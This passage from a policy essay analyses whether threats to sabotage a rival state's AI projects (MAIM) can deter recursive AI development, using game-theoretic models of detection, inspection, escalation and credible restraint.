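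*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes ways to measure how far companies have automated their research. Outsiders could use public sources to estimate some of these measures, such as how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. Others would reveal more about recursion but require internal company records. These include how researchers spend their time, what AI systems are allowed to do, and how often the company relies on AI for high-stakes decisions. The paper suggests that companies report some of this confidentially to governments. That would help A's own government, but a rival would still have to steal the reports or persuade A to share them.

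According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the work. B can therefore watch these measures rise without knowing at what level A will stop, or whether it will.

### Whether B would know in time

MAIM needs B to see A's project early enough to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks, the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, edits AI Frontiers.)

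Arnold thinks governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to track, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. For example, DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms, which satellite images could not have revealed.

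He also expects progress to come in bursts that may be over before a rival understands them. The work is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, and intelligence services would have to watch all of them. He counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States and several more in allied European countries.

Arnold describes two ways B could misjudge its rival's progress. The United States might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new design, and act too late. Or it might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that China was pulling ahead, and sabotage what was really a nationwide cloud computing service.

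The numerical example left out false alarms, which can prevent complete deterrence even when detection is very good. Suppose B has a 90% chance of detecting a real project but also a 10% chance of a false alarm. If A never recursed, B would know that every alarm was false and would ignore them all, so A could go ahead safely. In equilibrium, A goes ahead about 7% of the time and B attacks after about 69% of alarms. B attacks about 11% of the time overall, and 60% of those attacks hit a state that was not recursing. An 11% risk of attack is much better than the 84% in the earlier case, but it is still high for a system meant to keep the peace.

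Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States already have reason to spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM would remove the danger, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the threat will deter. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the same threat can prevent a project or lead to attacks on suspicion, depending on what B can see. If visibility is poor, that is still a problem for MAIM, even though the alternatives share it.

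Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how quickly recursion could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that it could happen in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

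Suppose B has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. Its chance of discovering the project is about 61% over nine months, just enough to deter A in the numerical example, but only 27% over three months. So the same intelligence service could be good enough to deter a slow recursion but much too weak to deter a fast one. B would also need to discover the project early enough for its leaders to choose a response and carry it out.

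MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which sets out Abecassis's criticism, argues that the proposed limits on AI development are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could draw an earlier one. That would help if B could see the earlier activity more easily than recursion. For instance, a limit on the size of data centres would be much easier to check than a limit on who does the research.

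But the earlier B draws the line, the more ordinary the activity it threatens to attack, and the more often A will want to do that activity for reasons unrelated to recursion. A could have commercial reasons to build a very large data centre, for example, and might lose far more by giving it up than by giving up recursion. A would also be less likely to believe that B would risk a war over a building that mostly serves customers.

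The United States and China are also unlikely to see each other's projects equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies have close ties to their government, and he expects their laboratories to be harder to infiltrate, though many of the companies publish their models. A threat might therefore deter an American project better than a Chinese one. If American companies improved their security to stop China stealing their models, they would also make it harder for China to see that they were not recursing. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of security.

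Uncertainty does not always lead to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that the standard models predict too much war because they assume that states know in advance how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and keep updating those estimates, which promotes peace. Such updating may reduce the risk of an attack when B doesn't know how much recursion would achieve. It helps less if B already expects recursion to be decisive and is unsure only whether A has started.

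### When seeing more is frightening

In the numerical example, better visibility helps because B sees whether A has started, which is what B cares about. Real intelligence is more likely to show B what A could do. Suppose inspectors confirm that A is not recursing but also find that it has the chips, software and AI systems to start next week. B would learn that A had complied so far, but also how little warning it would get if A changed its mind.

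Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a related point about warning time in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. If the monitors detected a forbidden run only after A had trained and copied the model, B would find out too late to act on it. Daley therefore wants checks that work during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed on beforehand.

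Daley also thinks the agreement would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead would be decisive, the state that is behind would welcome early warning, but the state that is ahead would lose part of its advantage by giving it. In the numerical example, by contrast, A was better off when B could see, because B can always stop A and is willing to attack on suspicion. If A's leaders think B is too weak or too cautious to do that, they will find secrecy much more attractive.

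### Inspectors who can also help an attacker

If A is better off when B can see what it is doing, A should be willing to open its data centres to inspectors. Yet Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman point out that states rarely make arms control agreements, even though these could save both sides the expense of an arms race. They argue that the information B needs to check on A can also help B attack it.

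*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) extends Debs and Monteiro's model by letting the state that might arm choose how much to reveal. Its rival can always use spies, satellites and intercepted messages, but it can use inspectors or reports only if the state opens up.

An agreement has to meet two requirements. B must be able to see enough to catch A cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But B must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement, which is the security requirement.

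A change to the numerical example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose that wrecking A's AI industry would be worth 3 to B even if A were not recursing. If an attack costs 4, B has no reason to attack when it knows A is not recursing. Now suppose inspectors raise B's chance of detecting a project from 30% to 60%, which is enough to deter A. The inspectors also learn where A's power lines and backup systems are, which cuts the cost of an attack to 2. B could now gain 1 by attacking even if A had kept every promise. A's leaders can foresee this, so they refuse the inspectors, and B's chance of detecting a project stays at 30%.

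A could try to pay B not to attack. Coe and Vaynman allow for such payments, but the agreement must still give B at least what it could gain by attacking an open A, and give A at least what it could expect if it threw out the inspectors and started to arm. If these two amounts add up to more than there is to share, no payment will save the agreement.

Without this conflict, Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. A could open up until B was nearly certain to catch any violation, and both would save what they would have spent on an arms race or lost in a war. So in their model, hidden information causes a war only if B also can't credibly promise not to misuse what the inspectors tell it. This is another commitment problem, but here the unreliable promise comes from the state that fears being overtaken.

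Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in arms negotiations between the two world wars. Britain resisted the inspections needed for a broad agreement because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was staying weak. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor on its own. Iraq's refusal of the most intrusive inspections before the 2003 war also fits this pattern, since its leaders believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime.

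Even a small number of inspections can be controversial. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they would also have given spies an opportunity. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

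Some features of AI should ease the conflict, and others should worsen it. Data centres are large, and private companies own many of them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports a great deal, which describes the United States better than China. But they expect inspections to be more intrusive where the forbidden activity is small, fast or similar to something harmless. They think warships are easier to limit than cyberweapons for this reason, and recursion looks more like a cyberweapon.

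Daley notes that the same chips may serve customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking A's use of them could learn how quickly A can gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that monitoring one would expose the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with distinct hardware, instead of trying to limit AI itself. That could reduce some fears, but recursion might happen on ordinary civilian chips in a company's own data centre.

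With AI, B could also use what it learns to catch up. Arnold warns that there is little difference between spying to see how close a rival is to superintelligence and stealing the secrets needed to get there first. Theft might reassure B if B is content to follow closely behind A, but A's leaders would be helping their rival advance.

New technology could let inspectors check what they need to while learning less about everything else. Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to prove how a company has used its chips without revealing details of the training. A state could then show that it had kept within a limit while hiding its algorithms. But he warns that better analysis also lets a rival infer more from harmless-looking data. A series of simple reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the reports until it had AI good enough to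 interpret them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes a similar argument about new technology in general.

Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A limits what inspectors can see because it fears spying. B is then less sure that A is complying, and opponents of the agreement within B demand more inspections, which makes A more afraid of spying. He suggests that the two countries start testing monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as scientists did for about two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he thinks AI is moving too fast for them to take that long.

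In more limited forms of MAIM, each side would rely on its own spies instead of inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is a closed agreement, which works only when spying is good enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. If recursion offers world dominance, that temptation could hardly be larger. MAIM's supporters are therefore right to want inspections as well, but then A must believe that B will not use them to plan an attack.

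### What B has to promise

A threat deters A only if A does better by stopping than by continuing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that this would be true under MAIM. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers argue that a state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

The numerical example supports part of this objection. It assumed that A would lose 5 from an attack, on top of the money it had spent. If A lost only its project, going ahead would be worth 10(1 − t) − 1, and B would need a 90% chance of detecting the project to deter A, instead of 60%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if A keeps trying, because A would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack.

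Deterrence also fails if A thinks B will attack whether or not A stops. "Stop or we will attack" includes a promise not to attack if A stops, and A has to believe the promise as well as the threat. This matters especially for recursion because A might get out of B's reach if it succeeds, but would remain vulnerable for years if it stopped.

Suppose B has a 70% chance of detecting A's project. Going ahead is worth 9 − (15 × 0.7) = −1.5 to A, so A should hold back and get 0. But if A's leaders think there is a chance s that B will attack later even if they hold back, holding back is worth only −5s. Once s is above 30%, they do better to go ahead and hope to succeed before B notices. If B's chance of detection were only 60%, going ahead would be worth 0, so any doubt about B's promise not to attack would make going ahead the better choice.

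B's own behaviour could create such doubts. Vague red lines and anonymous sabotage may work as threats, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but they make the promise harder to believe. If A's leaders don't know where the line is, they can't be sure they have stopped short of it. If their training runs keep failing and nobody admits responsibility, they can't tell whether the sabotage has anything to do with recursion or would end if they stopped.

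A might also worry that B would use the pause to overtake it. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But he expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. He adds that each side would be under pressure to cheat first unless it could check that the other was complying. B must therefore promise both to leave A alone and not to recurse itself.

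Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, lists three ways for a state to avoid attacks on its AI projects. It can protect or hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for instance by sharing technology. These methods can work against one another. If A hid its data centres to make them harder to hit, B would have a lower chance of detecting a project, which in the numerical example makes B more likely to attack on suspicion. To reassure B, A would have to reveal more, which is safe only if B reassures A in turn.

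Patell and Guest model a leader that tries to convince its rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. The promise that A needs from B should be easier to believe than that one, because A can retaliate if B breaks it. After pausing its research, A would still have its army, its nuclear weapons and the ability to start again. B therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise, which a dominant A would lack. B has the strongest reason to avoid missile strikes, because their origin would be obvious, and the weakest reason to avoid covert sabotage, which is how MAIM would probably begin.

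## Sabotage as limited force and the risk of escalation

B would lose much less from covert sabotage than from the war in Fearon's model, but sabotage would only delay A, whereas the war would settle the contest for good. A would keep its researchers and most of what they know, and could buy new equipment and start again.

B could choose from many methods. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says an attacker could target hardware, power supplies, the models or the people who build them, using anything from malicious code to long-range missiles. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against countries developing nuclear weapons. Delaney ranks the options from cyberattacks at the bottom to nuclear weapons at the top, and thinks China is much less likely to use those near the top.

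### What a delay is worth

In the jump case, A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in a year. Everything at stake is worth 10, and B can expect 3 from fighting now but at most 1 from peace.

Suppose B can instead use sabotage to delay A's rise by a year, and can repeat this every year. The two stay evenly matched and share the benefit equally, so B gets 0.5 a year minus s, its yearly loss from carrying out the sabotage. Over all future years, that is worth 5 − 10s. If s is 0.1, sabotage is worth 4 to B, more than either war or submission, so it can take the place of a war. If s is 0.3, sabotage is worth only 2, and B prefers war.

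A could therefore bring on a war by protecting its data centres. If better security raised B's yearly cost from 0.1 to 0.3, B would switch from sabotage to war. It would submit only if war also became too costly. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

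A's behavior in the example is strange, because it keeps paying for a project that B keeps wrecking. A would do better to abandon the project, unless it expected B to tire of attacking.

### Repeated strikes

*Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) studies this problem in conflicts between governments and terrorist groups. The title, a phrase associated with Israeli operations in Gaza, refers to a cycle in which a government attacks a group that has grown too strong, enjoys a quiet period while the group recovers, and then attacks again. A group has no reason to build if it expects to lose whatever it builds, and a government has no reason to attack if it expects the group to rebuild at once. Gibilisco shows that the cycle can occur even when both sides understand these incentives.

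In his model, the government sees what the group is building before it decides whether to attack, the group's capacity lasts until the government destroys it, and the contest has no final round. The simplified version below applies the same logic to A and B, with made-up numbers.

- Starting or restarting its project costs A 1. In each year that the project runs, A gains 1 and B loses 1.
- B always sees whether the project is running. Sabotage costs B 4 and shuts the project down before it affects either side that year.
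- Both sides value next year at 0.9 of this year.

Three outcomes are possible, depending on what each side expects of the other.

In the deterrence outcome, B attacks any running project and A never starts one. B's threat is believable because B would lose 4 from one attack that ends the project permanently, but 10 from living with it forever.

In the opposite outcome, A always rebuilds at once and B never attacks, because B would have to spend 4 every year to avoid a yearly loss of 1.

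In the cycle, each side acts unpredictably. Each year, B has a 47% chance of attacking a running project. After an attack, A has a one-in-six chance each year of restarting, so it waits about six years on average.

Attacks can continue in this example even though B always sees the project, whereas in the earlier example of a hidden project they stopped once B had a 60% chance of detecting recursion. Gibilisco's cycles can occur without secrets or a desire for revenge. Good intelligence makes deterrence possible, but the two governments also have to expect deterrence rather than one of the other outcomes.

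Raising the builder's costs can backfire. If A's cost of restarting doubles to 2, B's chance of attacking in the cycle falls from 47% to 29%, because A will now build only if B attacks less often. Gibilisco similarly finds that when building costs more, the group spends more time at high capacity. Raising B's cost of sabotage from 4 to 6 has a better effect. A's chance of restarting is then only about 7% a year, and the attacks are further apart. When Gibilisco fitted his model to data on rockets fired from Gaza, however, he found that changing the government's incentives would have comparatively little effect on the conflict in the long run.

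The analogy with AI is weakest where Gibilisco's model assumes that the government can always destroy what the group has built. With recursion, if B waits a year too long, A might be too strong to attack at all. B would therefore take too great a risk by letting the project run about half the time, and A has more reason to keep trying because it needs to succeed only once.

B's ability to sabotage may also decline. A reader of Delaney's review points out that if training becomes three times more efficient each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A could then do the run on a few computers at a secret site. If B's leaders expect this, they have a reason to attack while they still can, even if A's power is growing slowly.

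### A rule for deciding whether to attack

How likely must a decisive advantage be before sabotage is worth the risk? The simple rule below does not come from the published models, and its numbers are only illustrative. B should attack when

q·r·t·L > k + e·N

- q is the chance that the sabotage succeeds.
- r is the chance that recursion, if B leaves it alone, gives A a decisive strategic advantage.
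- t is the chance that A then uses the advantage against B.
- L is what B would lose in that case.
- k is the direct cost of the attack to B, including any limited retaliation.
- e is the chance that the attack leads to a major war.
- N is what B would lose in that war.

The left side is the loss that B can expect to avoid, and the right side is what B can expect to pay.

Suppose q and t are both 0.5, L and N are both 100, k is 1 and e is 0.05. The left side is then 25r and the right side is 6, so attacking is worthwhile once r is above 0.24. If A can rebuild, sabotage might avert only half the loss. The left side would then fall to 12.5r, and the threshold would rise to 0.48.

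| Change to the example | B attacks if r is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| The direct cost of the attack doubles to 2 | 0.28 |
| The chance of a major war doubles to 10% | 0.44 |
| The chance of a major war falls to 1% | 0.08 |
| The chance of success halves to 25% | 0.48 |
| The chance that A uses its advantage against B falls to 10% | B never attacks |
| A major war costs B five times as much | B never attacks |

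The direct cost of sabotage hardly matters here, because the risk of war makes up five-sixths of the right side. The chance of success matters more, but it cannot exceed 1. The chance of a major war and the chance that A would use its advantage deserve the most attention, because reasonable estimates of either could differ by a factor of ten.

Delaney gives reasons for both high and low values of t. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its core interests, and it might want to disable China early to stop it catching up. But even a dominant United States might not think this worthwhile, because a confrontation would divert resources from very rapid economic growth, and American cities would still be at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Another reader of his review doubts that members of China's Politburo would expect the United States to remove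 them from power.

The rule compares attacking with leaving A alone, which also carries risk. If the race itself carries a 3% risk of major war and an attack would bring the total to 5%, the attack adds only 2 percentage points, and the threshold falls from 0.24 to 0.12. This is the arithmetic behind Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the dangers come from the race itself. The reply is fair, but it also makes attacking look better to B.

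Judging each attack separately can mislead B too. A minor cyberattack with a 0.5% chance of leading to a major war may look safe, but ten of them carry a combined risk of nearly 5%. A government could gradually take on a risk that it would have refused to take all at once.

### Whether anonymous sabotage can deter

Critics of MAIM often compare it with mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped keep the peace in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney argue MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks that made nuclear deterrence work.

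Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because B does not wait for A to attack, and A's leaders can fear sabotage of their project without knowing who would carry it out.

That answers the objection as it applies to A's decision to start. It fits less well with their claim that early, limited sabotage can signal to A that it has crossed a line. A will understand the signal only if it knows who carried out the sabotage and why. If A knows, it can also retaliate, so B gives up much of the safety that deniable sabotage was supposed to provide. B could perhaps admit responsibility in private, which would inform A's leaders without putting them under public pressure to respond.

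Mueller points out that no country could bomb American data centres anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out. An attack small enough to conceal will probably also do less damage. In the rule, secrecy lowers e but usually also lowers the share of the loss that B averts.

### Retaliation in kind

A could try to deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage B's AI projects in return. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, doubt that this would work on a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook in chess to capture the opponent's queen. If A's project might bring A dominance while B's is a distant second, B may be happy to see both projects lost.

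Under this rule, if certain retaliation by A raised k from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise only from 0.24 to 0.40. To deter B even when B was certain that recursion would bring a decisive advantage, k would have to reach 20, a fifth of what B fears losing.

A therefore has to threaten something worse than sabotage, and B may not believe that A would carry out the threat. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons probably discourage large attacks on the American AI industry, because crippling such an extensive industry would take far more than a few small attacks. But he is certain that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies, perhaps not even A's own leaders, so B could cross it by mistake.

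Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat to sabotage another country's AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these words describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. They expect international norms to shift in favour of this kind of sabotage as governments learn what superintelligence could do.

Both sides could easily claim to be the defender. If A's leaders believe they are building a commercial product or protecting themselves against B, they will see B's sabotage as aggression, even if B calls it defense. Legal norms might not help B much either. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. The risk of escalation depends on how A sees the attack when it happens, and B can't count on norms having changed in its favor by then.

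### Climbing the ladder

David Abecassis of MIRI objects that sabotage would not do enough damage to make a determined rival stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B could begin with mild measures and increase the pressure, showing at each stage that it was willing to go further. If A ignored the pressure, refused to negotiate and protected its project, B would have strong evidence of A's intentions and could justify "sober next steps". They do not believe that a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

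This escalation ladder has two advantages. Delaney thinks China would start near the bottom, which would leave time for talks before an all-out war. Increasingly serious attacks would also be harder to dismiss than another warning. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American leaders might think it was bluffing.

However, each step up the ladder increases the risk of war. Suppose a covert attack would avert a tenth of B's expected loss, with a direct cost of 0.1 and a 0.2% chance of major war. If the other numbers stay as before, B should attack once r is above 0.06. Suppose instead that a missile strike has a 90% chance of stopping the project for good but a 30% chance of starting a major war. B should order that strike only if r is above about 0.69.

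B might therefore be quick to use covert sabotage but very reluctant to go beyond it. If A's leaders work this out, they may put up with the sabotage and carry on. Abecassis's objection is strongest in this situation, because the reply depends on A believing that B will escalate all the way. That threat would be credible only if B believed very firmly in a decisive advantage.

The ladder could also fail if A misreads a step. The American and Chinese armed forces and economies increasingly depend on AI infrastructure, so Delaney thinks an attack that B meant as limited could look like the start of a much larger one. He adds that the United States apparently could not be sure that any of China's long-range missiles carried conventional warheads, and American leaders might have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed. A very fast recursion would increase the danger, because B would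 have no time to start with the lowest steps.

Rehman and his colleagues add that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack. If A was not close to superintelligence, B would have risked war and prevented almost nothing.

One reader of Delaney's review is less worried about sabotage turning into a war, because hawks in A's government would have to win an argument against people who preferred the simpler option of sabotaging B in return. Assuming that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, the reader puts the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and the chance of direct strikes at perhaps 20%. This suggests a long, low-level contest that damages both countries' AI projects. That would be much better than a nuclear war, but neither side would have deterred the other.

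### The advantage of moving first

So far, B attacks because it fears how powerful A will become. In Powell's account, a first-strike advantage can cause a war even when neither side is growing stronger. A might strike to disable B's means of sabotage, and B might strike first to avoid losing them.

No peaceful division is safe if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the earlier example, striking first raised A's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.75, an advantage of 0.3. Each side lost 0.1 by fighting, or 0.2 in total, so no deal was safe.

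This calculation does not include A's future strength. The two could therefore fight over a project that would never have given A a lasting advantage, only because each feared being hit first.

An advantage from moving first is especially likely to rule out a safe deal when force is limited, because the fighting does little damage. If fighting would reduce each side's payoff by only 0.01, an advantage of 3 percentage points would be enough. In a nuclear war, the same advantage would be trivial compared with the damage. A first exchange of sabotage is therefore easier to set off than a nuclear war, and it could then escalate.

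Covert access to a rival's computers may also give a large advantage to whoever moves first. B loses this access if A discovers it, so B may feel pressure to use it soon. A likewise has a reason to attack B's cyber units before they can act. Mueller lists such attacks among the ways a state might protect its AI projects, but warns that they could directly or indirectly start a major war if they occurred between the United States and China. The winner of the race could also have a reason to strike in order to keep its monopoly.

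B could safely wait if it knew it could still stop A's project after being attacked, much as a nuclear power with a secure second strike can wait. But having several independent ways to sabotage A would make B look more threatening, and B would find it hard to prove it had them without helping A remove them.

### Which precautions calm a rival

A wants to discourage B from attacking. The table applies Mueller's three ways of averting an attack (protecting, threatening and reassuring) to the decision rule from A's point of view.

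| What A does | How it discourages an attack | How B might react |
|---|---|---|
| Protect: spread work over several sites | Lowers the chance of success | Little alarm, unless B relies on sabotage for its safety |
| Protect: hide the project | Lowers the chance of success | Suspects a secret bid for dominance |
| Protect: strike B's means of sabotage | Lowers the chance of success | Great alarm, and perhaps war |
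| Threaten: build forces for retaliation | Raises the cost of attacking | Fears that A will use the same forces to attack |
| Threaten: get better at identifying attackers | Makes retaliation more likely | Little alarm |
| Reassure: share technology | Makes peace more attractive | Less suspicion, but B is also better able to attack |

Protection is expensive because A has to pay for it whether or not B ever attacks. It may also achieve little if A leaves some weak points, since B can choose where to strike. Mueller adds that a low chance of success discourages an attack only if attacking has some downside for B. If a cyberattack were almost free and carried almost no risk, B might as well keep trying.

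Mueller thinks most protective measures would not alarm a rival much, because they add little to a state's ability to attack. That is the usual test for weapons, but it may be the wrong one for recursion. If B thinks that A's data centres are about to make A dominant, a backup data centre takes away B's last means of stopping A. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against drastic hardening because of this fear. Mueller's view is more plausible if B sees AI as mainly a commercial technology, because B would then see a second site as good engineering.

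They also differ over how vulnerable AI projects are. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that a modern data centre is large, hot and hard to bury, while Mueller stresses that the American AI industry as a whole is big, varied and full of duplication, and so would be hard to cripple. Both can be right. If A could complete recursion at any one of ten sites, and B had an independent 90% chance of disabling each, B would have only a 35% chance of disabling them all.

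The location of data centres affects the risk of escalation. Mueller mentions that a state could put likely targets near civilians to make its threat to escalate more believable. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should favour remote sites, where sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. But building there also makes a rival more willing to attack.

The ability to trace attacks is one of the few measures Mueller considers desirable without qualification. It makes secret sabotage less tempting and does not threaten anyone who leaves A alone. It could still make escalation more likely in a crisis, because a government that has publicly identified its attacker may find it hard to do nothing.

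Reassurance is meant to make peace look better to B, rather than make an attack look worse. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because they were desperate about the alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. He thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. He expects reassurance to be harder between the United States and China than with other countries, because each already suspects the other and pays more attention to the other's actions than to its words.

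A could even leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack, so that B knew it could punish any later misbehaviour. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily do this, because its AI industry has too much duplication and private companies own most of it.

### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that the strikes damaged three sites. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power failures, and its fire suppression systems damaged some equipment by flooding it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later issued a list of targets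 that, according to Balents, named dozens of facilities run by American companies, including Microsoft and Google.

The attacks are good evidence that a much weaker country can damage commercial data centres with drones, but they reveal little about the risk of escalation, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and was not trying to stop anyone's AI research. Iranian state media said Iran attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This supports Delaney's point that a data centre's military uses can change how people see an attack on it.

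A few months later, Jacob Stokes considered attacks meant to stop a rival's AI. Stokes is a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. The headline overstates his recommendation by making it sound like a call for air strikes. Stokes also wants the United States to talk to China about AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would give American leaders an alternative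 to attacking or falling behind.

MAIM's supporters want each country to hold back because the other might sabotage it. Stokes's recommendations would instead prepare the United States to stop China while leaving it free to build AGI itself. Chinese leaders who read them would find a possible threat but no promise that American companies would also hold back.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also points to the think tank's close links with the US government and warns that its ideas could become official policy. The commentary treats even the discussion of strikes as a sign of hostility and does not suggest that China should slow its AI work in response, though one newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders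 think.

According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If an important data centre failed for no obvious reason, American and Chinese officials could use such a channel to ask each other about it before anyone retaliated.

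## Whether the leading state can bind itself to restraint

In the jump case, B attacks because it cannot rely on A's promises about how A will behave once it is dominant. A hotline would let A explain a failed data centre, but it would not show B how A will behave then. A could prevent the attack by making its promises believable, and Patell and Guest look for ways to do this. They use "restraint" for a policy of not threatening other countries' survival even with the power to do so, and "trampling" for the abuse of that power.

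"Preventive War and the Deterrence of AI Recursion" treats the United States as the leader and presents restraint as serving American interests. A preventive war would do Americans severe harm even if they won, so giving up the option of trampling its rivals may be a small sacrifice for the United States to make to avoid one. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

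Besides the power shift problem, which makes today's costs look trivial to a much richer A, Patell and Guest describe a type shift problem. The usual models of signalling give each government a fixed "type", here restrained or aggressive, and B has to work out which type A is. But a real government's type can change, because an election could bring in new leaders or the same leaders could find domination more appealing as it came within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so B has no past behaviour to go by and may assume the worst.

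### The penalty has to exceed the gain

The appendix to their paper treats the problem as a game with three moves.

1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and gives B some costly assurance.
2. B decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to trample B. Trampling is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It costs B V_B, which is more than c. If A holds back, both get 0.

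Suppose an aggressive A would gain 10 (V_D) by trampling B. If A has accepted a penalty of 8 for doing so, it would still come out 2 ahead. If the penalty is 12, even an aggressive A would lose 2, so it holds back and B can safely wait. The penalty therefore has to be at least V_D, and it has to be hard to escape. If A thought it had an even chance of avoiding the penalty, the penalty would have to be at least 20.

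The same rule explains why a penalty of just over 0.22 a year was enough in the jump case. A had promised B only 0.22 of the benefit, so A could gain no more than that by breaking its promise. V_D likewise depends on what A could have without subjugating anyone. Patell and Guest point out that a dominant United States could outgrow its rivals, and might prefer that to ruling as a tyrant. If so, V_D would be fairly small. It would be larger if A's leaders feared that B would catch up and become dominant in turn.

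Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from Quek (2021).

| Signal | When A bears the cost | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off investment in making AI systems follow published rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year |
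| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them |

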